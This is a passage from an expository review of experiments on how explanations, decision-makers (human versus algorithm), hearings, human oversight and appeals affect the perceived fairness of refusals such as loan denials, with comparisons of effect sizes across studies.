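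Messages to people who have already lost can also improve perceived fairness. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner (2023), in *How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, tested statements in which a leader of the loser's own party reminded supporters of the rules of democratic decision-making. For Carol, the equivalent might be a florists' association vouching for the bank. In a Swedish survey, losers rated the decision 0.93 points less fair than winners did, and the message raised losers' ratings by about the same amount, according to the experiment's supplement. In Norway the gain was only 0.35 points. A politician who only lamented the loss made no detectable difference there. If acceptance rose by 0.42 for each unit of perceived fairness, as in the earlier experiments, less than half of these gains would carry over to acceptance, and in the case of the phones almost none did.

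People who dislike a decision may also doubt the reasons the decision-maker gives. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016) asked Swedish adults to imagine that politicians had decided whether to let more immigrants stay permanently. In some versions the politicians had followed the public debate closely, and in others they had also explained their views. Both actions made people somewhat more willing to accept the decision, and worked better than following majority opinion. But people who disliked the decision were much less likely than its supporters to believe that the politicians had paid attention, even though the researchers had written the text to leave little doubt. A follow-up study of residents during a real local dispute, where the politicians' efforts were harder to see, found the same bias.

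### From policies to personal refusals

A ban on religious symbols differs from a refused loan because a town vote doesn't assess the losers individually and reject them, and they share the defeat with their neighbours. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their claim to policies for this reason. They cite Leung, Tong and Lind, who suggest that procedures may matter less for collective decisions than for a person's own dealings with the police or a planning office. The procedures also differ, since banks don't decide loans like Carol's by referendum. None of the 27 experiments tested whether giving people a reason for the decision helped.

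This is a fair objection to applying the 0.04 figure to bank letters, but it doesn't show that procedures outweigh outcomes in personal decisions. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found much larger effects from outcomes than from procedures. The researchers who ran those experiments treated the outcome effects as manipulation checks, which showed that participants had noticed whether they won, and said little more about them.

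Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They told the workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker read how the algorithm had been built, saw its error rates for different groups, and passed a quiz on the description. The workers then predicted their own result and entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their record. The researchers actually chose "pass" or "fail" at random, and told the workers this at the end.

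They also varied whether the algorithm was biased. In the unbiased version, its error rate was between 6 and 7 percent for every group. In the biased version, it was 2.6 percent for men and 10.7 percent for women, and ranged from 0.7 percent for white workers to 14.1 percent for those in the "other" racial category. Workers then answered six questions rating the algorithm's fairness, and the researchers averaged their ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

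Failing lowered the score by 1.03 points, and bias lowered it by 0.40. A worker's own result mattered about two and a half times as much as evidence that the algorithm made far more mistakes about some groups than others. That ratio depends on the error rates the researchers chose, and larger differences between groups might have narrowed it. The table also didn't show whether the errors helped or harmed the groups, so some workers may not have known how to interpret it.

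The workers' reactions may have been more reasonable than they seem. Most workers (426 of 579) expected to pass, and someone who is sure she deserves to pass would conclude from a "fail" that the algorithm makes mistakes. Two of the six questions were about mistakes and the quality of the decisions, so she could sensibly give a lower rating. But failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail, and this explanation fits them less well.

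Wang and colleagues varied four parts of the procedure: whether the organisation published details of the algorithm, who had built it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None had a significant overall effect on perceived fairness, and together they explained less than 1 percent of its variation. Publishing the details even made workers react more strongly to bias, by about half a point. Wang and colleagues suspect that some workers didn't believe the descriptions or didn't know what to conclude from them. One worker wanted human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought it was fair because no Amazon employee could make an error.

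This experiment addresses the objection about group decisions better than the one about reasons. The workers had a personal stake, if only for a few minutes, but nobody told them why they had failed. Publishing an algorithm's features and accuracy is different from telling Carol about her card balance. The experiment also measured perceived fairness but not acceptance. In the path model, it shows that A can be close to zero and C large for an algorithm, but it did not measure B or D.

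### Where the procedure comes out ahead

In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril adapted the Swedish model for a survey of 939 people in Portugal and got the opposite result. A mayor had to choose between restoring neglected heritage buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people, and always chose accessibility. Different groups read that the mayor had consulted residents or met behind closed doors, had taken advice from independent experts or only from party colleagues, and had published the documents beforehand or released them later on request. The fair version had a larger total effect on satisfaction with the mayor's office than getting the preferred project did, at between 0.37 and 0.48 against about 0.2 on a common standardised scale.

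The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Magalhães and Abril measured support for the authority, and Lind and Tyler had concluded decades earlier that such support depends more on procedure than reactions to a single outcome do. The losers in Magalhães and Abril's study also lost very little, since few people who want an old building restored would be upset by a new ramp. Several of the unfair procedures in the study were also plainly bad. The results from the classes that had to vote twice also suggest that an institution gains more by fixing an unfair procedure than by improving a decent one.

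Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, prefer to judge a procedure against the one it would replace, because nearly every procedure fails if it must make losers as content as winners. In twelve experiments with 5,352 participants in Sweden and the Netherlands, people always rated a process with citizen participation fairer than one that left the decision to representatives, even when they disliked the result. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, found the same among 2,083 South Korean adults. Both supporters and opponents of a new park or a school merger thought the process more legitimate when a citizens' forum had discussed the plan, and the effect was strongest among people who distrusted elites.

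Both results concern path A, which Esaiasson and colleagues never denied. Kim and colleagues left out acceptance because they thought a hypothetical case could not capture it well. Their comparison with the existing procedure is still the useful one for a bank choosing between two letters. The bank cannot approve everyone, so it needs to know whether one letter works better than the other, even if both leave the applicant unhappy.

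### Whether an average hides the losers

Esaiasson and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no interaction between outcome and procedure, whereas Brockner and Wiesenfeld had found one in many studies. The disagreement matters because only losers need persuading to accept the decision. If a fair procedure helped only losers, and losers made up half the sample, an average effect of 0.04 would mean an effect of about 0.09 on losers, which is still only about a quarter of the outcome's average effect.

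The Swedish experiments were poorly suited to finding such a difference. With equal groups, the margin of error for an interaction is twice that for an overall effect, so an interaction had to be about 0.16 or larger for E1 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is larger than the procedure's whole effect, and many of the other experiments had fewer participants. Failing to find an interaction in any one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

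Later research hasn't settled the matter. Magalhães and Abril found a significant interaction in the expected direction for transparency but not for consultation or neutrality. In South Korea, the citizens' forum helped opponents of the school merger more than supporters, but the reverse was true for the park. The evidence closest to personal decisions comes from *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States*, in which de Blok and Kumlin surveyed the same people three times about their experiences with welfare services. Poor service damaged political trust less among people who felt they had been able to voice their views. But this study again measured perceived fairness and trust in institutions, so it can't show how much an agency would gain by offering more opportunities to speak.

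Even the small average effect could be worth having. Suppose that half of a bank's refused applicants would accept their refusal, that their answers vary as much as those in E1 and follow a bell curve, and that a better procedure raises acceptance by the Swedish average. Another 6 or 7 in every 100 would then accept it. For a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year, that is more than 6,000 additional people accepting their refusal, and the bank would only have to write a better letter. Approving the same people would please them far more, but those who could not afford the loan would begin to default.

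## Which explanations make an automated refusal seem fairer

Henning and Langenbach tested most of the explanations a bank could include in a refusal letter in a single experiment. About half of their 4,250 participants read refusals from a human official, and the rest read the same refusals from a machine.

### Five kinds of letter

Each participant read about the asylum seeker, the mother and the student in random order, with the same kind of letter for all three. The official's letters ended with "Yours sincerely, Meyer". The machine's letters began with a statement that no human had taken part in the decision, and ended with a note that a machine-generated letter is valid without a signature. Between 408 and 436 participants read each of the ten combinations of letter and decider.

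The middle columns below show how many points each kind of reason added to fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The last column shows how much fairer participants rated the official than the machine when both sent the same kind of letter. All figures are adjusted for age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Letter | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Official's lead over the machine |
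|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | – | – | 0.58 |
| Placebo | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Every kind of reason helped, even the placebo, and reasons about the particular case helped most. The causal and counterfactual letters did about equally well, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

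When the letter gave no reason, participants rated the fairness of the official's decisions at about 3.2 and the machine's at about 2.7. Causal letters, the most effective kind, raised these averages to about 4.0 and 3.9. The middle of the scale is 4, so the average rating rose from somewhat unfair to neither fair nor unfair. The published standard errors suggest that ratings of a single case had a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points, so for automated decisions the placebo raised ratings by a little under 0.2 standard deviations and the causal letter by about 0.7.

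Reasons about the particular case also raised the machine's fairness ratings more than the official's. They closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two, while the placebo closed none of it. Henning and Langenbach checked whether the official's ratings were too close to the top of the scale to rise further, and found no sign of this. A machine that sent a causal letter scored higher than an official who sent a placebo or a general rule, at about 3.9 against 3.6. An authority that automates its decisions and gives case-specific reasons may therefore seem fairer than one whose officials make the decisions but cite only the regulations.

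### The same kind of letter in three cases

The three cases differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The next table again shows the gain over a letter with no reason, with human and automated decisions combined.

| Letter | Asylum seeker | Daycare | Master's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| General rule | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Causal | 0.63 | 1.46 | 0.96 |
| Counterfactual | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

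In the master's case, the general rule did worse than the placebo. Henning and Langenbach suggest that its length may have put readers off, since it was much longer than the other two cases' rules. Another possible reason is that the letter didn't make clear why the student was refused. It gave an admission limit of 2.10, and her final grade was 1.90. Lower grades are better in Germany, so she had met the only numerical requirement in the letter, and readers had to guess that her degree in business psychology was the problem. The causal letter cleared this up by adding that her 8 credit points in physiological and biological psychology were too few.

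The reason for refusing the asylum seeker was easier to work out. The general rule allowed transfers for family reunification only to join a spouse or a minor child, and participants already knew that he wanted to join his sister. In his case, the causal letter scored only 0.23 points higher than the general rule, compared with 0.77 for daycare and 0.79 for the master's programme. Perhaps a letter seems fair when readers can see how the facts led to the refusal, whether the authority explains the connection or they work it out themselves. Three cases are too few to establish this, but it explains the odd results better than the amount of information does.

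The daycare case was the only one in which the causal and counterfactual letters clearly differed. In the causal letter, the authority told the mother that the centres she had chosen had no free places. In the counterfactual letter, it told her that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home. The causal letter gives the authority an excuse, since it can't offer places that don't exist. In the counterfactual letter, the authority comes close to blaming the mother for wanting to walk her daughter to daycare. A lender who tells Carol what she should have owed on her cards also risks seeming to blame her.

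Counterfactuals may do better in other settings. Henning and Langenbach cite an experiment by Warren and colleagues about legal driving limits, in which people trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones. Sometimes the two hardly differ. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compared them in smart homes and offices, included a scene in which nobody could have changed any of the relevant conditions, and there the two explanations gave the same information in different words. The asylum seeker's counterfactual was similar. He would have got his transfer if his wife, rather than his sister, had been living in Hamburg, which restates the rule but gives him nothing he can act on.

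### Losing a job to a better candidate

Henning and Langenbach's participants judged other people's refusals, whereas Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine being refused themselves. The study used rejection letters adapted from Gilliland and colleagues (2001). Participants imagined being Ms or Mr Huber, who had applied to be a senior marketing manager and had been asked interview questions that felt too personal. Half were told that the interviewer was a human recruiter, and half that it was an AI chatbot, which also chose the candidates for the next round.

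The rejection email either gave no reason or said that the chosen candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in the industry and in senior management. Participants then rated the employer on five-point scales. The table shows how much the reason raised ratings for each interviewer. It also shows the probability of a difference between the two effects at least as large as the one observed if the reason raised ratings equally for both interviewers.

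| Rating | Effect of the reason, AI | Effect of the reason, human | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Fairness of the process | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.142 |
| Personal treatment | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| Willingness to recommend the employer | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.181 |

These effects are between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations for the AI, and all four are statistically significant. For the recruiter they are about 0.2 or less, and only the effects on process and treatment are significant at the 5 percent level. Gilliland and colleagues had found that describing the successful candidate made the outcome of a human decision seem fairer, but the Austrian study did not reproduce that result.

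Malin and colleagues had expected a reason to help the recruiter more than the AI. Instead, it helped the AI more on all four ratings, though the difference was clear on only two. Malin and colleagues still count their prediction as supported on the other two, process fairness and recommendations, because the differences there were not significant. That is a mistake, since an inconclusive result in the opposite direction does not support a prediction. The study does not show whether a reason helps the AI more on those two ratings or helps both about equally.

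Ratings were low overall. The highest average on any measure was 2.32 out of 5, for the process in which the recruiter gave a reason. The AI's decision with a reason scored 2.18 for outcome fairness, the same as the recruiter's decision without one. The description of an unpleasant interview probably lowered the ratings, so they may be weak evidence of how people would rate rejection letters after a pleasant one.

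Both experiments suggest that giving reasons improves the perceived fairness of a machine's refusal more than a person's. This may be because applicants assume that a recruiter who signs a refusal has read their file, but don't know what a machine has looked at. If so, an informative reason would tell them, while a placebo would not. This would fit Henning and Langenbach's finding that placebos did not narrow the gap between machines and people, but neither team asked participants what they thought the machine had considered.

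The Austrian reason was also less specific than a causal letter, because it described the successful candidates and left Huber to infer the cause of the refusal. Malin and colleagues had no placebo group, so they cannot show how much the content of the reason mattered.

### Comparing one style with another

Earlier experiments found less. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and explained the decisions in four styles. The first listed how strongly each fact had counted for or against the person. The second was a counterfactual, which they called a sensitivity explanation. The third gave outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation, and the fourth described the most similar case in the system's records. In an example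 of the fourth style, the insurer told a driver named Sarah that she did not qualify for the cheapest premium because Claire, a customer with very similar driving habits, later had an accident.

In one online study, 325 people each read twelve cases with one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference, except to how fair the process seemed in the loan cases and how appropriate people found the facts the system had used. In a smaller study, 65 people saw several lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. Here the style affected most measures, and explanations based on a similar customer did worst, especially compared with counterfactual ones.

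Binns and colleagues suspect that people who repeatedly see one style of explanation stop noticing it and focus on the cases instead. The larger study was also likely to miss small differences. With 65 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but the gap between Henning and Langenbach's causal and counterfactual letters was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The case descriptions may have weakened the effects further, because they already listed the facts about each applicant.

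The main tests that Binns and colleagues report in this study compare four groups, evidently the four styles, and leave out the people who saw no explanation. They show that the choice of style mattered little, but any style could still be better than none. The tests therefore don't settle whether explanations have mixed effects, though researchers sometimes cite the study as evidence that they do. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later comparison of the same four styles and a fifth based on an audit of the system. In that study, the outcome affected perceived fairness more than the style did.

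Binns and colleagues also had 19 people think aloud as they read the cases. Several objected to judging someone by what another customer had done. One approved of a lender's counterfactual explanation, saying the lender should "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another complained that statistics about women's bank accounts contained nothing anyone could act on.

Six years later, Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, tested whether people want an explanation they can act on. (This is Markus Langer, not the Ellen Langer of the copying-machine study.) They asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. One bank gave no reason. Two said the applicant's bank balance or monthly income was too low. The other two advised the applicant to earn 10 percent more or borrow 10 percent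 less for a better chance next time.

On a five-point scale, letters with a reason or advice scored 1.05 points higher for fairness than the letter with neither. Letters with advice scored 0.32 points higher than those that only named the problem. Participants thought borrowing less would be easier than earning more, but they found the bank that suggested borrowing less slightly less attractive. Langer and Valera point out that people ask for a certain amount because they need it.

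These effects are probably larger than a bank would see, because participants read all five letters and could compare a helpful bank with an unhelpful one, while most applicants get one letter at a time. Langer and Valera also acknowledge that the advice may have worked because it told people more about how the system decides, rather than because they could use it. They warn that someone who follows the advice and is refused again may react worse than before. The young woman in Günther and colleagues' example, who saves for two years to reach the balance her bank suggested, would have good reason to react worse if the bank refused her again.

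### How much to explain

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied the amount of explanation rather than its style. They trained a model on real home-loan decisions, picked applicants it had refused, and showed the cases to 397 people. The first group learned only that the company had refused the loan. The second also saw the eleven facts the model used, the third saw those facts ranked by importance, and the fourth saw the ranked facts and three counterfactuals.

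The main measure was whether people thought they had received enough information about the decision. On a five-point scale, average scores rose from 2.71 with no explanation to 2.93 with the facts, 3.30 with the ranking and 3.68 with the counterfactuals. This is weak evidence about fairness in general, because people who receive more information will tend to say they were better informed. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness are better evidence. They rose from 3.01 with no explanation to 3.10 with the facts and 3.43 with the ranking. The further rise to 3.51 with the counterfactuals could be due to chance.

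The bare list of facts had no detectable effect on either measure. One reason may be that only the groups who saw the list learned that a machine had made the decision, which could have cancelled some of the benefit. The list also included gender, marital status and education, and some participants wanted to know why these mattered or how much. Even in the group with the most information, 22 percent asked for more, and one participant who thought it unfair to use gender wanted to know how much it had affected the result.

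*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), an earlier pilot with 58 people, did measure how fair the procedure seemed. Perceived fairness scored 3.28 among people who saw only the facts and 3.91 among those who saw everything. But the result weakened after adjustment for gender, and the researchers urged "utmost caution" because the sample was so small.

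The usual evidence that more information doesn't always help is an experiment that Kizilcec published in 2016. According to *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023), Kizilcec found that trust in an algorithm fell once transparency passed a certain point. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) cites the same experiment as evidence that short written explanations build trust. These accounts can both be true if people welcome a few sentences but lose patience with a page. Schoeffer and colleagues found no such turning point, but they had deliberately kept their explanations short. The length at which a refusal letter begins to do harm is therefore unknown, and it probably depends on how much the reader cares about the decision.

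Public agencies can also be open by letting outsiders inspect the algorithm. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared this access with explaining the decision, in one case about a refused visa and another about suspected welfare fraud. Henning and Langenbach report that explanations made the automated decisions seem more trustworthy. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. The online replication catalogue FORRT, in its entry on the original study, records the result as mixed because explanations increased trust again, but so did access, which had not done so in the original. The finding about explanations is therefore firmer than the one about access. It also fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues on Amazon's online workers, in which publishing details of the algorithm had no overall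 effect on perceived fairness.

### Courtesy and content

The 1978 copying-machine study offers one explanation for the placebo's effect. When the experimenter asked a small favour, 60 percent of people let her use the machine first if she gave no reason, 93 percent if she gave the placebo reason that she had to make copies, and 94 percent if she gave a real reason. When the favour was larger, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 percent, in the same order. Ellen Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake and agree if the request seems to include a reason, but consider the reason itself when the favour is larger.

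Henning and Langenbach's participants had nothing at stake in a stranger's daycare application, so they were in much the same position as the people asked for a small favour. If they were following a script, the placebo might have no effect on a mother who has really been refused a place. But their placebo cited the applicable regulations, which implied that the authority had not acted on a whim, and some readers may have found that worth knowing. Carol's placebo letter doesn't imply even that, because it tells her only that she did not qualify. The effect of Henning and Langenbach's placebo also varied between cases. When an official decided, it did no better than giving no explanation in the asylum seeker's case, but about as well as the causal and counterfactual letters in the student's.

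Another possibility is that people appreciate the effort to explain. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In an experiment with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the rationale or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. In another experiment, with 1,005 people, they added specific instructions for getting the desired result, and an early abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), calls the effect on trust "limited but real". Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Testing this would require a placebo group, and people may care more about content when the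 answer is no.

Henning and Langenbach did include a placebo group, so we can estimate how much of a causal letter's effect comes from receiving any reason at all. For automated decisions, the placebo added 0.30 points, the general rule a further 0.18, and the facts of the case another 0.74. The rule and the facts therefore account for about three-quarters of the causal letter's total gain of 1.22. For human decisions, the placebo added 0.39 points, the general rule nothing, and the facts of the case 0.48, so information accounts for only about half of the gain. A courteous but empty explanation seems to help more when a person made the decision, while an automated refusal depends more on giving the actual reason. The causal letters were also longer, but length alone is unlikely to explain their effect, because the general rule was longer than the placebo and did little better.

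This estimate assumes the reason is a good one. Every causal letter in the German experiment cited something most people would accept, such as a lack of places or a missing course. None revealed that the authority had counted the applicant's gender or neighbourhood against her. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it conflicted with their idea of fairness. A bank with an embarrassing reason might get better ratings if it gave a placebo explanation, or a purpose explanation that leaves out the facts. A convincing reason can also rest on a mistake, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are a poor way to discover errors in the data.

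None of these experiments shows that refused applicants would accept the decision, and Henning and Langenbach did not ask about acceptance. The Swedish experiments on group decisions allow a rough estimate. A causal letter from a machine raised perceived fairness by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. That equals 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Esaiasson and colleagues used, more than the average gain of 0.12 from their fairer procedures. In their data, acceptance rose by 0.42 for each unit of perceived fairness. At that rate, the causal letter would raise acceptance by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and a placebo would raise it by about an eighth of a point. Both estimates are probably too high, because the 0.42 may overstate the effect of fairness on acceptance.

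Real applicants might also rate the letters differently from onlookers, but the German data are suggestive but mixed on whether their ratings would be higher or lower. Parents rated the daycare refusal 0.15 points less fair than people without children. But people who had dealt with the allocation of daycare places, or were close to someone who had, rated it 0.21 points fairer than people with no such experience.

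## Whether the decider, a hearing or an appeal matters more

When a bank refuses Carol a loan, how fair the refusal seems to her could depend on whether a model or a loan officer assessed her application, whether she had a chance to speak before the decision, and whether she can appeal. Any of these might matter more than the wording of the refusal letter.

### Bad news from a machine

Henning and Langenbach's participants thought an official's refusals were fairer than a machine's, although specific reasons narrowed the gap. In *For Me or Against Me?*, however, Choi and Chao (2024) found that people sometimes find bad news fairer when it comes from a machine. They ran six experiments with a total of 2,794 participants, and five of the experiments were about imagined decisions at work. In the first, 177 students in Asia played an intern who was arguing with another intern over credit for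 a project and an offer to return to the company. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled the dispute. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale. Those who won rated it 0.23 points less fair, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 421 American adults and a bonus at stake, gave similar results. Losers rated the AI 0.53 points higher than the manager, and winners rated it 0.31 points lower, but again only the losers' difference was significant. The outcome still mattered more than the decider. Losing lowered the manager's rating by about 1.8 points in the first experiment and 2.4 in the second, and lowered the AI's by about 0.9 and 1.5.

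In two more experiments, participants imagined that they had crashed a car while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The company let them off, suspended them for three months or fired them. The AI had an advantage over a human decider only when the decision was to fire them. Participants thought dismissal by the AI was fairer, and those who thought their dismissal fairer were more willing to accept it and felt more committed to the company. This corresponds to the indirect effect A × B in the Swedish path model, so it depends on whether perceived fairness causes acceptance.

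The remaining two experiments were meant to explain the effect. In one, 218 students clicked on dots as they appeared on a screen. Whatever their score, they were told that an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice round unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more. Students in the AI group thought their judge was fairer, and those who thought so did better in the final round. Choi and Chao attribute this to a belief that AI is unemotional. In their analysis, that belief linked the decider to perceived fairness and performance, while a belief that AI is objective did not. But the students reported these views after the final round, so a good score may have improved their opinion of the judge.

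In the last experiment, all 1,092 participants lost the bonus, and some of those judged by the AI also read that algorithms can learn the biases of human managers. Choi and Chao conclude that this reminder removed the AI's advantage, but their figures don't establish that. They interpret each coefficient as a comparison between two groups, but because of how they coded the groups, it compares one group with the average of all three. This is why two supposedly different comparisons gave identical results. When the coefficients are read correctly, the AI's lead over the manager was about 0.29 points without the reminder and 0.16 with it, a drop that could easily be chance.

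The lead of 0.29 in the last experiment is also smaller than the leads in the first two. In the first two, the AI had learned from ten years of personnel data while the manager had ten years of experience, so some participants may have thought the AI was better informed. In the last experiment, both worked from the same company manuals.

### Good news from a machine

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how customers react when an algorithm or an employee accepts or rejects their application. Accepted customers reacted less positively to the company if an algorithm had made the decision. Contrary to what managers predicted, this difference was smaller among rejected customers.

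Their explanation is that people like to take credit for good news, which is easier when another person has recognised their merits. Rejected customers protect their self-esteem by blaming the decider "no matter who or what made the decision", Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton in *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?*. If Carol's bank can afford only a few loan officers, it might do better to have them sign the approvals.

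In both sets of experiments, a machine compared better with a person when the news was bad than when it was good. The results differ on whether people took bad news better from a machine than from a person. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants, who hope to gain something, pay more attention to the decider when they succeed, while employees, who already belong to an organisation and fear losing their standing, pay more attention when they fail. But a bonus and a job offer are also things to gain, so this distinction doesn't clearly separate the studies.

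The questions asked may explain more of the disagreement. Choi and Chao averaged ratings of how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was, so two of the three items concerned bias. In *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, Demirdag (2022) ran four experiments with 3,121 people and found that they considered algorithms less biased than humans but trusted them less and were less satisfied with their decisions. They valued human emotion more than they minded human bias, except in tasks such as handling data, where emotion is of little use. An AI's lack of emotion could therefore raise its score on Choi and Chao's scale but lower customers' opinion of a company that uses it.

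### Who judges, whose case it is and what is at issue

Imagining oneself as the person refused is evidently not enough to make the machine seem fairer. Choi and Chao's participants imagined a decision about themselves and thought the machine fairer, while Henning and Langenbach's judged other people's refusals and did not. But the Austrian participants who imagined that they had lost a marketing job generally rated the recruiter above the AI.

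The task probably matters more. A manager who settles a quarrel between two colleagues may like one of them better, so an AI's lack of emotion is an obvious advantage. In most of their experiments, Choi and Chao also told participants that the AI would consider the employee's past behaviour, which answers a common complaint about machines. The Austrian chatbot had to judge people from a personal interview, where many would expect a recruiter to notice more than a chatbot would.

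In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared different amounts of human involvement in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Fully automated decisions scored lowest for fairness, partly because people thought them less accurate. But human decisions scored lower in policing than in the other two settings. People seem to compare a machine with the particular human it would replace, and to trust some of those humans less than others.

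Their own experience may affect that comparison. Choi and Chao describe research in which people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm to a human evaluator until they learned that the algorithm had been trained on earlier human decisions. If Carol thinks loan officers look down on flower sellers, she may welcome the model until she learns that it was trained on loan officers' decisions.

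### A hearing before an algorithm

Thibaut and Walker argued that people value the chance to present their case. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether this holds when the judge is an algorithm. Each of 1,710 Americans read one case in which a man was denied either a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack during his robbery. The researchers described both the human and the algorithmic judges as highly competent.

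In half the versions, John got a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his arguments, credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied whether the judge's reasoning followed a flowchart that John could check or was too complex to describe simply.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and the flowchart by 0.31. The algorithm lowered ratings by 0.35 points in the camera case and 0.56 in the manslaughter case, but the study was too small to show whether the stakes or the moral judgment involved made a difference.

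Chen and colleagues repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. The algorithm's penalty was 0.58 points this time, and the hearing and the flowchart again added about 0.3 points each. The average ratings below show how much the hearing added for each kind of judge.

| Judge | No hearing | Hearing | Gain from the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |

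A hearing before an algorithm clearly helped. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between this gain and the gain from a hearing before a person, and they rightly conclude that people do not consider a hearing before an algorithm meaningless. But people may value it less. The gain was smaller with an algorithm in both studies, and the difference was larger in the first. In an average of the two studies weighted by precision, a hearing adds about 0.17 points less when the judge is an algorithm. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

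The researchers also propose "algorithmic offsetting", giving an algorithm's decisions procedural advantages that a human's decisions lack. In the bail study, an algorithm that held a hearing and used the flowchart seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. This could help a court that can afford a computer that transcribes speech but not hearings before human judges. But a human judge who also held a hearing and used the flowchart would still have seemed fairer than the algorithm.

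The hearing and the flowchart each raised ratings by about 0.17 standard deviations, and replacing the algorithm with a human raised them by about 0.32. Henning and Langenbach's causal letter raised fairness ratings of automated decisions by about 0.7. The studies differ in country, setting and wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a specific reason raises ratings more than a hearing does. Participants in the flowchart condition read that John could work out how much each factor had counted, but they were not told the amounts, so it is not a fair test of explanations.

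A specific reason may also offset some of people's dislike of automated decisions. In five further experiments with 2,535 participants, Demirdag found that people thought they understood less about how algorithms decide than about how humans do, and trusted algorithms less as a result. Showing them the information behind a decision, which in one case was about a loan, increased their trust and satisfaction.

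### Human review and the right to appeal

Banks often combine these measures, so it helps to vary them in one experiment. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge a bank's refusal to lend money to a customer called Kim. They varied three parts of the procedure:

- **Explanation.** Some participants saw how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. The others saw only which facts the bank had asked for.
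- **Human oversight.** In some versions a bank employee checked any decision about which the algorithm had low confidence. In the others the process was fully automatic.
- **Appeal.** Kim either could not appeal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide again from the original information.

They also varied whether Kim wanted the loan for a home or a holiday, which made no difference to the main results.

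Explanations improved informational fairness, the judgment of whether Kim had received good information, and accounted for 22 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The right to appeal improved procedural fairness and accounted for 14 percent of the variation in that judgment that the other factors left unexplained. The two kinds of appeal did about equally well. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had some effect.

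These results are less surprising given the questions participants answered. People who receive an explanation will naturally say they received more information, as in Schoeffer and colleagues' study of home loans. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness was, in effect, whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the right to appeal had by far its largest effect on that answer. The right to appeal also improved answers about whether Kim had a voice, so it did more than make participants notice the appeal.

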